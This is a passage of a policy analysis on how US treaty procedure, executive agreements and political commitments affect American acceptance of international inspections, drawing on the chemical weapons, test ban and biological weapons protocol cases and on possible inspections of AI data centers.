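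The treaty then goes to the Senate's Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can recommend it, oppose it, send it on without a recommendation or do nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). The chairman largely controls what the committee takes up, so a single senator can often stop a treaty by keeping the committee from acting on it. Bills die at the end of each two-year Congress, but a treaty stays with the Senate until senators dispose of it or send it back, so it can wait for decades. If the committee has approved a treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it when the Congress ends, the committee has to approve it again.

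A treaty that leaves committee goes on a list called the Executive Calendar, and the majority leader chooses when to bring it to the floor. Debate can then go on indefinitely unless every senator agrees to a limit or 60 of them vote to end it. After that vote, debate can continue for up to 30 more hours. If a treaty has 67 firm supporters, they can always end a filibuster, but doing so may take most of a week of the Senate's time.

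Senators may amend the treaty itself, but the other countries would then have to agree to the change. Instead, senators usually attach conditions to the resolution of ratification, the text on which the Senate votes to give consent. A simple majority can add or remove a condition, and only the final vote on the resolution needs two-thirds. Even if the Senate consents, the president may decline to ratify the treaty, for example because no president could meet the conditions.

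### The sixty-seventh senator

Suppose all 100 senators are present and ranked from most to least willing to accept a treaty. Under a simple majority, the 51st senator would decide the outcome. An ordinary bill that faces a filibuster depends on the 60th. A treaty depends on the 67th, so the president has to bargain with a senator well into the skeptical end of the ranking rather than one near the middle. Absences help a little because the rule counts only senators who are present, so 66 votes are enough when 99 senators vote.

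Democrats took nine Republican seats in the November 2026 election. They will hold 56 seats, counting two independents, when the new Senate meets in January 2027, according to *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026). Stevenson calculates that they would need 11 Republican votes to override a presidential veto, and they would need the same number to approve a treaty. That is half as many as President Clinton needed for the CWC in 1997, when there were only 45 Democrats. But 34 votes are enough to block a treaty, and Republicans will still have 44.

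This assumes that Republicans are the reluctant party, which may be wrong while Donald Trump is president. Only the president can send a treaty to the Senate, so until January 2029 any inspection treaty would need Trump's support. Some Republicans who would vote against a Democrat's treaty might vote for Trump's. If all 44 did, the treaty would still need 23 Democratic votes.

The election also means that Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, is due to become chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). He could move a treaty along quickly but cannot make Trump submit one.

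### Why treaties with enough votes still wait

The Senate has never voted on the Law of the Sea convention, even though more than two-thirds of senators, enough to approve it, have at times supported it. Clinton sent it to the Senate in 1994, and his successors kept it on their lists of priorities. Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, think the Senate often leaves such treaties without a vote because it could spend the time on other business.

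Considering a treaty has an opportunity cost because it takes Senate time away from issues voters care about more, such as health care or taxes. A State Department official who handled treaties told Kelley that "treaties don't have a constituency". Opponents too few to defeat a treaty can therefore still stop it by delaying it. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican and former chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, complained in 2009 that the prospect of delay made the leaders of both parties reluctant to force a vote.

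To test the idea, Kelley and Pevehouse assembled a list of 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that required the Senate's consent. Nobody keeps a public list of treaties that presidents have signed but not sent to the Senate, so they searched several treaty databases and checked the result with the State Department. Presidents had sent 320 of the 352 to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years. The Senate took another two years on average, though it took 41 years on one treaty. The United States ratified about three-quarters of the signed treaties.

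They then used a survival model, which estimates how much each factor lengthens or shortens a wait, to analyze the president's stage and the Senate's separately. Surprisingly, presidents took longer to send treaties to the Senate when their party held more seats in Congress. An increase of one standard deviation in seats lengthened the wait by nearly a quarter. Presidents with higher approval ratings were slower too. Strong presidents apparently prefer to use the Senate for other business.

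In the Senate, treaties moved about 40 percent more slowly in years without a presidential election, when domestic bills have a better chance of passing. Treaties that required new legislation took about 40 percent longer than others. Both delays were larger when the president's party held more seats. Treaties also took nearly 40 percent longer for each standard deviation that the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee was more conservative, as measured by voting records.

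Kelley and Pevehouse also estimate that needing legislation adds six years to a treaty's wait. That is longer than the average wait of two years because they calculated it for a human rights treaty under a Republican president, and human rights treaties are by far the slowest kind. The percentages are a better guide for other treaties.

Arms control treaties did not wait longer than environmental ones once the model accounted for the other factors, so the Senate does not seem to single out arms control. But an inspection treaty that covers private companies will nearly always need a new law. The CWC did, and Congress took another 18 months to pass the legislation.

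Kelley and Pevehouse left out bilateral treaties, most of which are routine agreements on matters such as tax and extradition. Their results therefore can't show whether the Senate treats a missile treaty with Moscow differently from a treaty with a world body, which is the comparison that matters most here. Opportunity cost also explains only why the Senate delays a treaty that few people care about, not why 51 senators voted against the CTBT.

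### A coalition for the chemical weapons treaty

*An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower 2008) explains American treaty decisions by whether the president builds a bipartisan coalition large enough to win two-thirds of the Senate. Scholars often attribute American reluctance about treaties to exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is a nation apart, or to hegemony, its position as the dominant power. Bower objects that both change slowly, while American decisions vary a great deal. The two-thirds rule is fixed, so it cannot fully explain that variation either.

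Bower compares the CWC with the CTBT because they had much in common. During both votes, Clinton was president, Republicans controlled the Senate, and Jesse Helms chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Both treaties also imposed bans related to weapons of mass destruction. The Senate approved the CWC by 74 votes to 26 in 1997 but rejected the CTBT by 48 to 51 in 1999.

The CWC should have won the Senate's consent easily. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations had negotiated it, Bush had signed it, and American law already required the country to destroy its chemical weapons. The military chiefs and the chemical industry supported it. In 1996 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended consent, subject to 7 conditions and 11 declarations, in *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. Clinton's officials, busy with Bosnia, Haiti and Somalia, assumed that this support was enough and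 did little to persuade anyone.

The treaty's opponents were more active. Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan official who ran a small think tank called the Center for Security Policy, sent senators many papers attacking it. Then Bob Dole, Clinton's Republican opponent in the 1996 presidential election, wrote to the majority leader, Trent Lott, expressing doubts about the treaty. Moderate Republicans began to withdraw their support, and in September the administration asked Lott to call off the vote just before it was due.

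When that Congress ended, the treaty went back to Helms's committee. The president wanted the treaty, so Helms demanded concessions that had little to do with chemical weapons: changes at the United Nations, a reorganization of the State Department, a law on missile defense, and amendments to two other arms control treaties.

This time Clinton campaigned for ratification, including in his State of the Union address. Cabinet members wrote newspaper articles, and retired generals and Republican former officials lobbied senators. Supporters commissioned a poll that found large majorities for the treaty, even among conservatives. Bower cites a report that Helms dropped some demands because of the poll, not wanting Republicans to look like the party of poison gas. The Senate also faced a deadline, since the convention would take effect on April 29, 1997, with or without the United States.

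Lott and Clinton set up negotiations, and Helms and Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, led the discussions in the Senate. On April 17 all senators agreed to vote the following week. Clinton (1997), in *Statement on the Senate Decision To Bring the Chemical Weapons Convention to a Vote*, said that the two sides had settled 28 conditions and would leave five disputes to the full Senate. The agreement also took the treaty out of Helms's committee on April 23. Helms could have blocked the agreement, because it needed unanimous consent. He must have decided that this bargain, along with a separate compromise that Bower mentions, was better than holding out.

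### What the votes cost

The convention forbids reservations, which countries usually use to exempt themselves from part of a treaty, so the Senate attached conditions binding the president instead. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* describes several that concerned the OPCW and its inspectors. Besides requiring warrants and keeping samples in American laboratories, the Senate capped the annual American contribution at $25 million, adjusted for inflation, and ordered the president to withhold half of it until the OPCW had an independent office to audit how it handled secrets. Half could also be withheld if an OPCW employee leaked an American company's secrets and the OPCW would not waive that person's legal immunity. Another condition encouraged the Pentagon's inspection agency to help companies prepare for a visit if they wanted help.

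Helms had put 33 conditions in the resolution, which appears in the Congressional Record's *Senate Executive Resolution 75* (1997). The Senate adopted the first 28 together and removed the last five, which would have required the following:

- Russia had to have ratified the convention, be complying with it, and have settled earlier disputes about its chemical weapons.
- China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and every other state that the United States considered a sponsor of terrorism had to have joined.
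- The president had to reject all inspectors from countries that sponsored terrorism or had recently violated American nonproliferation law.
- The other members had to have agreed to delete the convention's promises of defensive assistance and weaken those on chemical trade.
- The director of central intelligence had to have high confidence that the United States could detect a violation involving one metric ton of chemical agent within a year.

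Four of the five conditions would have kept Clinton from ratifying, because they demanded things he could not certify by April 29. The Arms Control Association says all five would have done so and calls them "killer" conditions, but Clinton could still have ratified with the fifth, which would have restricted which inspectors could enter American plants. The convention already allowed members to reject inspectors. The Senate left that choice to the president, and Congress did the same in the 1998 law.

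The last condition set a detection standard that the convention could not meet. The Senate adopted another of Helms's conditions, which cited the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor compliance. According to the Congressional Record, a senator who argued for removing the detection standard conceded that no treaty is perfectly verifiable, but said inspections could still slow a weapons program, make it more expensive and produce evidence to convince doubtful allies. Most senators accepted this argument and approved the treaty, knowing that its verification was imperfect.

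Lott announced his support at the last minute, after more than 12 hours of continuous debate, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Senate Approves Treaty To Ban Chemical War*. All 45 Democrats voted in favor, so 29 Republicans must have joined them, seven more than the treaty needed. All the votes against the treaty came from Republicans, although Republican presidents had negotiated it.

### The test ban

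Clinton was the first leader to sign the CTBT, in September 1996. Helms again kept the treaty in committee, insisting that the administration first submit two other agreements, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and changes to the treaty limiting missile defenses. Clinton's officials called the test ban their top foreign policy priority, but according to Bower, they hardly campaigned for it and put no senior official in charge.

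In the spring of 1999, Jon Kyl and a few other Republicans quietly began gathering votes against the treaty. Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, did not know this, and he threatened to stay on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and disrupt business until Republicans scheduled a vote. In late September Lott suddenly offered one, to be held within about a week, after ten hours of debate and with almost no room for amendments.

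Democrats had been demanding a vote so publicly that they could hardly turn this down. Their leader, Tom Daschle, also thought the treaty's popularity would push moderate Republicans into a compromise. It didn't, and the Senate rejected the treaty on October 13.

Bower says the terms amounted to rigging the process, since the Senate usually spends weeks or months on a major treaty. The short floor debate probably mattered less than the lack of negotiation beforehand. The CWC's supporters had spent two and a half months negotiating conditions before its final debate. Nobody had done the same for the test ban, and a week was not enough time to do it.

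The opponents made two main arguments. They said the United States could not be sure its nuclear weapons would remain safe and reliable without testing them. They also said other countries could cheat while the United States kept its word. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and smaller explosions are harder for distant instruments to detect.

This complaint was that the treaty would catch too little, but the American negotiators had gone into the talks wanting a more limited inspection system, along with permission for very small tests and a right to leave after ten years. Other countries made them give up all three. Bower thinks these provisions would have appealed to moderate Republicans such as Lugar, who voted for the CWC but refused to support the test ban. Tighter limits on inspection might therefore have won votes in the Senate while making the treaty even harder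 to verify.

Bower concludes that presidential leadership made the difference between the two treaties. Leadership surely helped, but the treaties differed in ways that weaken the comparison. The CWC banned weapons that the United States was already destroying, while the CTBT restricted weapons that it meant to keep. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories gave the test ban only hesitant support, and no industry lobbied for it, so even a better campaign would have had much less support to draw on. There is also a risk of judging leadership by results, since a president who wins will always seem to have led well. Bower's evidence partly avoids this problem, because the CWC had different outcomes when Clinton neglected it in 1996 and when he campaigned for it in 1997.

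Doubts about verification can't have been decisive on their own either, since senators had accepted a ban despite similar doubts two years earlier. They were presumably more willing to do so when the ban didn't require the United States to give up anything it wanted.

### How much the rule explains

The two-thirds rule did defeat the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. On December 4, 2012, the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favor, but with 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes. Eight Republicans had joined the Democrats, and their combined votes would have been enough under most other voting rules. Kelley and Pevehouse list this treaty among those that fail for lack of political support. That is accurate in that it lacked the two-thirds majority the Constitution requires, though most senators supported it. The treaty would not have sent inspectors to any country, because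 its members report to a committee of experts instead.

No inspection treaty has won a majority in the Senate but fallen short of two-thirds. The CTBT failed to win even a simple majority, though the vote may understate its support because senators knew it would fail. A Republican with mixed feelings had no reason to anger colleagues by voting for it, and might have voted differently if one more vote could have saved it. The two-thirds rule also made Kyl's task easier, because Lott could safely offer a vote once 34 senators were firmly opposed, rather than 50.

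The BWC protocol and the fissile material treaty never reached the Senate, but defenders of the account reply that presidents drop treaties they expect to lose, and this does happen. In 1995, when Clinton wanted to submit the Convention on the Rights of the Child, Helms and 26 other senators introduced a resolution urging him not to. They were seven short of the 34 needed to block a treaty, but Clinton still did not submit it. Kelley and Pevehouse also found that presidents waited longer to send treaties to the Senate when the committee chairman was more conservative, and when the most conservative senator was further to the right. Both results suggest that presidents anticipate opposition in the Senate.

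Other results in the same study weaken the reply. Presidents were less likely to send treaties to the Senate when their own party was strong, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of defeat were the main thing holding them back. They also sent more than nine out of ten of the treaties they signed, so holding one back after signing is unusual. Anticipating defeat could be much more common before signature, when negotiators decide what to accept, but Kelley and Pevehouse studied only signed treaties, and the BWC protocol and the fissile material treaty were never signed.

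The timing of the BWC decision gives the reply little support. When the Bush administration rejected the protocol in July 2001, Democrats had just taken control of the Senate, and Biden, who had helped negotiate the conditions for the CWC, had replaced Helms as chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Republicans still had more than enough votes to block a treaty, so a cautious president might have expected to lose. But the committee was friendlier than the one Clinton had faced in 1997, and the administration did not try to find out what conditions would win 67 votes.

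The two-thirds rule explains why the United States limits the inspections it accepts better than it explains why it refuses others. Because the CWC needed 22 Republican votes, its supporters had to bargain with senators who disliked it, and they had to concede more after their first attempt failed. In 1996 the committee had asked for 18 conditions and declarations, and a year later the Senate attached 28 conditions. Under a simple majority rule, 45 Democrats and six Republicans could have approved the treaty, perhaps with far fewer protections against the inspectors.

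## Executive agreements and political commitments in place of treaties

A president who can't get 67 senators to approve a treaty can often make the same promise through an executive agreement or political commitment. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* examines 7,966 agreements from the State Department's lists of treaties in force between 1982 and 2012, of which only about 5 percent were Article II treaties. If the two-thirds rule were the main obstacle to inspection, we would expect presidents who wanted inspection to have arranged it by these other routes.

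The table lists those routes from the strongest in law to the weakest.

| Route | Who must approve | Binding under international law | Who can end it | Arms control example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and ordinary majorities of both houses | Yes | Disputed: the president, perhaps only with Congress | SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 |
| Executive agreement under an existing treaty | The president, relying on a treaty that the Senate has approved | Yes | The president, as its terms allow | Agreements with the OPCW on testing laboratories |
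| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | The president, as its terms allow | Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 |
| Political commitment | The president | No | The president, at any time | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

### Approval by both houses

Congress can approve a congressional-executive agreement after the president has negotiated it, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. Far more often, it passes a law authorizing a type of agreement in advance and leaves the details to the executive branch.

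President Nixon used the first method for half of the SALT I accords, which he and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty, which limited missile defenses, went to the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds vote. The Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, went to both houses, which approved it by joint resolution that September. Senator Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat, added a request that no later treaty leave the United States with smaller long-range forces than the Soviet Union, so senators can attach demands to this kind of agreement too. The agreement involved no inspectors because each side relied on its own satellites to watch the other.

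Nixon could not have put the freeze into effect on his own. A 1961 law (now 22 U.S.C. 2573) forbids officials acting under an act of Congress from committing the country to militarily significant cuts or caps on its forces or weapons, except through a treaty or an agreement that Congress authorizes in a further law.

This prohibition would probably not stop a president from promising only inspections. Inspecting a commercial data center does not limit forces or armaments, although capping the computing power that the military may use for AI might. The U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* chapter defines "arms control" to include verification and inspection, but the prohibition does not use that term. It also covers only actions that "obligate" the country, which seems to leave out nonbinding promises. A president's lawyers could also argue that it restricts only actions taken under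 acts of Congress, not those based on the president's own constitutional powers.

### Agreements under an existing treaty

When the Senate consents to a treaty, it may also be approving later agreements to carry the treaty out. The State Department has cited the CWC and the laws implementing it as authority for agreements with the OPCW on testing how well laboratories analyze chemical samples, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The Supreme Court has upheld such an agreement with Japan about criminal trials of American troops, partly because senators knew about the planned agreement when they approved the underlying treaty.

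Presidents face opposition when they use executive agreements to change what the Senate approved. In November 1996 the Clinton White House told Congress that the president would sign and implement new agreements on the ABM Treaty without the Senate's consent, although a 1994 law required it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run* called the plan a direct challenge to the Senate's authority. Clinton agreed in 1997 to submit the changes to the Senate, but he never did, and they never took effect.

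The United States has joined no treaty that provides for inspecting AI companies, so a president has no treaty on which to base an executive agreement for such inspections. That could change if the Senate approved a general AI treaty that left governments to write the inspection rules later.

### Agreements by the president alone

A sole executive agreement rests only on the president's constitutional authority. The State Department has claimed that authority for a security agreement with Ukraine and for the multilateral agreement that set up the Board of Peace. The Supreme Court has let presidents settle financial claims against foreign governments through such agreements, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the courts have said little about how much further the power extends.

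Foreign experts have entered at least one very sensitive American site under such an agreement. In May 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed on a joint experiment in measuring nuclear explosions, which went ahead without a vote in Congress on the agreement. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test at the Nevada Test Site that August, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan the next month. The two governments then added on-site inspection to an unratified 1974 treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests. The Senate consented to the treaty in 1990, when it could take the 1988 visit to Nevada into account.

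### Political commitments

Presidents can also make promises that do not bind the country under international law. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that such promises increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith were among Spiro's new sovereigntists.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment that President Obama never submitted to the Senate as a treaty. Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear program and give IAEA inspectors broad access in return for sanctions relief. President Trump abandoned the deal in May 2018 without asking Congress. The inspections were all in Iran, so the deal did not test whether the United States would host inspectors itself.

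Congress did get a chance to stop the deal, under the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which it had passed that spring during the talks. The act requires the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days, and Congress then has 30 days to vote on a resolution of disapproval, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). The president may not relieve statutory sanctions in the meantime.

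Under the law, the president could veto a resolution disapproving the agreement, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him. The agreement could therefore survive with the support of 34 senators, the same number that can defeat a treaty. Obama did not need his veto, because 42 senators blocked the resolution in September 2015.

The law is still in force, and it caused another argument in June 2026, when Trump signed a memorandum of understanding to end the war with Iran. The State Department treated the memorandum as nonbinding. Senators of both parties insisted on their right to review a nuclear deal, although the memorandum left the nuclear program to 60 days of further talks. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Roll Call that Congress would have to vote on the final deal if the negotiators wanted "something other than a political agreement".

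The White House sent Congress the text on June 18, and four days later the Treasury paused sanctions on Iranian oil. Small Wars Journal (2026) argued that the pause appeared to break the 30-day rule. A writer for Just Security agreed that the law barred early relief, but wanted Congress to repeal it because the delay could wreck the diplomacy. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reported that fighting soon broke out again. The war was still going on in November.

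No similar review law exists for AI, but Congress would at least learn of most promises under the Case-Zablocki Act. The 1972 act required the State Department to send Congress the text of executive agreements, and Congress extended it in 2022 to important nonbinding promises. The current text in the U.S. Code, *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, requires the secretary of state to report each month on any nonbinding instrument that "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on foreign policy. The law also covers any nonbinding instrument that the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. The report must include each instrument's text and the legal authority for it.

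A promise to open American data centers to foreign inspectors would almost certainly qualify, unless it was made under the authorities of the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. The law exempts such instruments, which could leave out promises about military AI. It also gives Congress no power to approve or reject the instruments reported to it. The reports themselves may come late. In June 2026 Congress's auditors urged the State Department to make them more timely and complete, and in August a federal judge allowed a lawsuit over missing and delayed publications to proceed.

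### Would it be better to stop using treaties?

Hathaway (2008), in *Treaties' End*, argues that Congress should approve nearly all agreements that now require a two-thirds Senate vote as congressional-executive agreements instead. She found that almost no other country makes international law the way the Constitution's treaty clause does, and she found no rational basis for the American practice of using treaties for some subjects and statutes for others. She traces this division to historical accidents, including the Bricker fight of the 1950s. She argues that involving the House would make agreements more democratic and prevent a small minority from holding them up.

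Her argument about enforcement is the most relevant to inspection. Many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Such a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate and then majorities in both houses to pass the law, as the CWC did. A congressional-executive agreement is itself a statute, so Congress can approve the agreement and change domestic law in one act.

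Hathaway also argues that a commitment made by statute is more reliable than one made by treaty, because Congress has a stronger claim to a say before the president withdraws. She admits that the law on this is unsettled. The end of the INF Treaty at least supports her doubts about treaties. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, but Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush had done with the ABM Treaty in 2002.

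Nyarko reached the opposite conclusion about reliability. He used survival analysis to estimate how long agreements stay in force, adjusting for the president who signed, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate. He estimated that a typical agreement had about a 14 percent chance of ending by the close of the period if it was a treaty, and about a 40 percent chance if it was an executive agreement.

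Nyarko's explanation is that a president who takes on a hard Senate fight shows other countries that the promise is serious. If so, treaties should have the biggest advantage when the president has little Senate support. His estimates imply that the treaty form cut the risk of an agreement ending by about 73 percent when support was low and 69 percent when it was high. The difference is small, and he calls the evidence preliminary.

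The finding has little bearing on Hathaway's proposal, because she counts only agreements that Congress approves after negotiation as adequate substitutes for treaties, and there are very few of those. Nearly all the executive agreements in Nyarko's data rest on broad authority that Congress gave in advance. He could not separate these from sole executive agreements. But treaties still lasted longer when he dropped the shortest-lived tenth of the agreements, assuming those were the sole agreements. Presidents may also choose the treaty form for promises they expect to last. And an agreement can end because it has served its purpose, as the SALT I freeze was meant to do after five years.

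Hathaway's route also carries a constitutional risk. Most scholars think treaties and congressional-executive agreements are interchangeable, but a minority disagree. Louis Henkin, who shared the majority's general view, warned that doubts might arise if a president used a statute for "a major alliance or disarmament arrangement". An agreement among the great powers to limit AI could closely resemble disarmament.

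### A promise of access to a data center

If a president promises another government that its experts may enter an American data center and check what the chips are doing, how much of that promise the president can keep depends mostly on who owns the building.

Federal sites, such as a supercomputing center at an Energy Department laboratory, would be the easiest for a president to open to foreign inspectors without a treaty. The executive branch runs these sites and decides who visits, as it did at the Nevada Test Site in 1988. Laws on classified information still apply, and Congress has generally barred citizens of China and Russia from the nonpublic areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless the secretary of energy grants a waiver. A president could show foreign experts a good deal at such a site, but they would learn little about how private companies train their models.

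Contracts give the president somewhat more power over companies. An agency buying computing services could require the seller to admit foreign inspectors, and an agency leasing out federal land for a data center could require the same of its tenant. Companies with existing contracts would have to agree to add the condition. A condition that has little to do with what the agency is buying would also invite lawsuits, like those that blocked President Biden's 2021 vaccination requirement for contractors' employees. A company that disliked the condition could give up the government's business, which might be a small part of its revenue.

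The president could also ask AI companies to admit foreign inspectors voluntarily. The Constitution doesn't prevent a company from inviting foreign experts in, but several parties may have to agree: the company that owns the building, another that rents the computers to train its models, and customers whose data is on the same machines. Showing advanced technology to foreign visitors can also count as an export that needs a license, which executive branch officials could grant. But those officials couldn't stop a company from withdrawing its consent after the first visit.

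If a company's owner refuses to admit foreign inspectors, the president needs a statute to compel access. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. A promise to a foreign government would not supply that authority. An Article II treaty might not be enough either, because in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Court refused to enforce treaty obligations that Congress had not put into domestic law.

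The existing law that comes closest to authorizing foreign inspections is probably the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest models. It allows inspections of private premises, but for the purpose of administering the act. A court would have to read it very broadly to let in another government's officials. A dependable system would need a law like the 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for warrants and escorts. Congress would also have to appropriate money for any American dues to an international inspectorate.

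### Why so little inspection came by the other routes

In the early 1960s, before the nuclear safeguards treaties, the United States let IAEA inspectors into a few of its own reactors under agreements with the agency that were not Article II treaties and so did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. One of the reactors was at the Yankee power plant in Massachusetts, which belonged to private utilities. As in the Nevada experiment, the executive branch wanted the visits and nobody had to force an owner to accept them.

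A route other than a treaty probably would not have saved the agreements that the United States refused. The CTBT lacked even a simple majority in the Senate, so it would have failed as an ordinary bill too. The Bush administration rejected the BWC protocol and fissile material verification on their merits, without looking for a way around the Senate.

The statutory route's advantage over a treaty is also smaller than it first appears. Because of the filibuster, a congressional-executive agreement needs 60 senators in practice, unless Congress agrees in advance to a guaranteed vote, as it often has for trade deals. The House must also approve it. In the new Senate, Democrats would need four Republican votes, instead of the 11 needed for a treaty. An agreement that compels private companies needs a statute whichever form it takes, so its supporters will have to win over the House and probably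 60 senators.

Defenders of the two-thirds explanation can still point out that presidents do not feel free to replace treaties with other kinds of agreement. In 2002 Senators Biden and Helms, who agreed on little else, told the State Department that a new nuclear agreement with Russia had to come to the Senate as a treaty. They noted that every significant arms control agreement of the previous three decades except SALT I had been submitted that way. President Bush gave them a treaty, which Russia also wanted. Because senators have defended their role, the absence of inspection agreements approved by statute doesn't prove that the two-thirds threshold has no effect.

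## Pressure from the defense establishment and industry

Before an inspection agreement reaches the Senate, officials from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies have to agree on what the United States can accept. Some of them run the laboratories and bases that inspectors would visit, and others look after the interests of companies that would also be inspected. If these officials and companies expect to lose more than they gain, they may block the agreement before anyone considers whether it is constitutional. The BWC protocol failed at this stage in July 2001, so it offers the best evidence about who decides whether the United States accepts inspections.

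### What the BWC protocol would have required

In 1991 the United States blocked talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), arguing that no international body could verify a ban on germ weapons. It agreed only to let a group of experts study the question (Ward 2004, *The BWC Protocol*). The Clinton administration shared these doubts but thought more openness would still discourage cheating. The convention's members agreed in September 1994 to negotiate, and talks began in 1995, with Ward as deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001.

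By 2001 the draft had grown to 343 pages, with brackets around the many disputed passages. On March 30 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text instead. Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, describes what it proposed:

- Each state would declare the sites that would be most useful to someone making germ weapons. The text exempted many defense sites and most drug plants, and it asked for no confidential information.
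- An international staff would make "transparency visits" to declared sites chosen at random. The visitors could not take samples, and the host country would control their access.
- The staff could also make "clarification visits" to settle questions about a declaration, including whether a state had left out a site that it should have declared.
- A state that suspected a violation could request an investigation of any site, declared or not. This was the protocol's version of a challenge inspection.

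Nobody expected a random visit to find a germ weapon. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's former deputy director for intelligence, who argued that a government making such weapons would want to hide the work in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If that plant might receive visitors, the government would probably move the work to a secret site, which would be riskier and more difficult.

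American officials made much the same case to Congress in September 2000 (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). Ambassador Mahley testified that the protocol would never let the United States detect a violation with high confidence before it became a military threat. He still thought the protocol worth having because it would make cheating more complicated and expensive. The subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, summed this up as "it won't do much, but it's better than nothing", and noted for the record that Mahley was nodding.

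### The rejection in July 2001

Ten months later Mahley told reporters in Geneva that having no protocol was better than having this one. Diplomats had heard rumors of a policy review in Washington for months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress*. But few states expected the United States to reject the negotiating format along with the draft, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002). *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) recounts that in the two days before Mahley spoke, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries had backed the chairman's text as the basis for a final agreement.

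Mahley's main objection was that the protocol would not help anyone verify compliance. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognizable plants, so inspectors can visit all of them. But almost any sizable biological facility could switch to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands. He said in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that countries would therefore declare an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Most visits would be in the countries least likely to cheat.

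He also said that the protocol endangered defenses against biological weapons. The United States had the largest biodefense program of any country at the talks, so it had the most to lose from disclosure. Declarations broad enough to reveal a violator's weapons program would also reveal American biodefense work.

His last main reason was the risk to business secrets. A plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the arrangement of its equipment can show a competitor how to produce more cheaply. A company that hid all of this might look guilty, and a rival or hostile government could then spread accusations that would be expensive to disprove.

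Mahley's point about verification was a good one, but it had been just as good in September 2000, when he thought the protocol was worth having anyway. He did not flatly contradict himself, because he had been defending the American negotiating position then, and the chairman's text did not adopt all of it. But the government had changed its judgment of whether a small gain in openness was worth the risk, even though the number of American laboratories was the same as ten months earlier.

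Rosenberg, who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), adds that the United States had itself weakened the draft. By her account, American negotiators insisted on loopholes for biodefense sites, opposed declarations of production plants other than vaccine plants, and were responsible for the ban on sampling during visits. Nearly all the other Western countries had wanted a stronger protocol.

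### What the drug companies wanted

American drug companies were already wary of foreign inspectors when the talks began. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to let one another's officials visit biological sites, and in February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The State Department coordinated the visit badly, which made the industry more suspicious of international inspection. The Americans and British got little in return, because Russia kept them out of the areas they most wanted to see. By 1996 the three governments had abandoned the arrangement.

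In a July 1998 paper, the drug industry's main trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), warned that on-site inspections could expose companies' trade secrets, damage their reputations and raise the price of medicines. Amy Smithson, a weapons specialist, quotes the paper in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011), an online discussion.

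The association did support some kinds of inspection, however. In August 2000, members of PhRMA and FAS committees set out where they agreed and disagreed in a joint article, Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues' *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*. Both groups supported declarations and challenge investigations. FAS also considered the other visits essential, while the industry thought they would achieve too little to justify the risk. The article proposed that site managers, not the government, decide what visitors could see at private plants. It also proposed that companies approve any declaration about their own sites and comment on proposed inspectors before the government accepted them.

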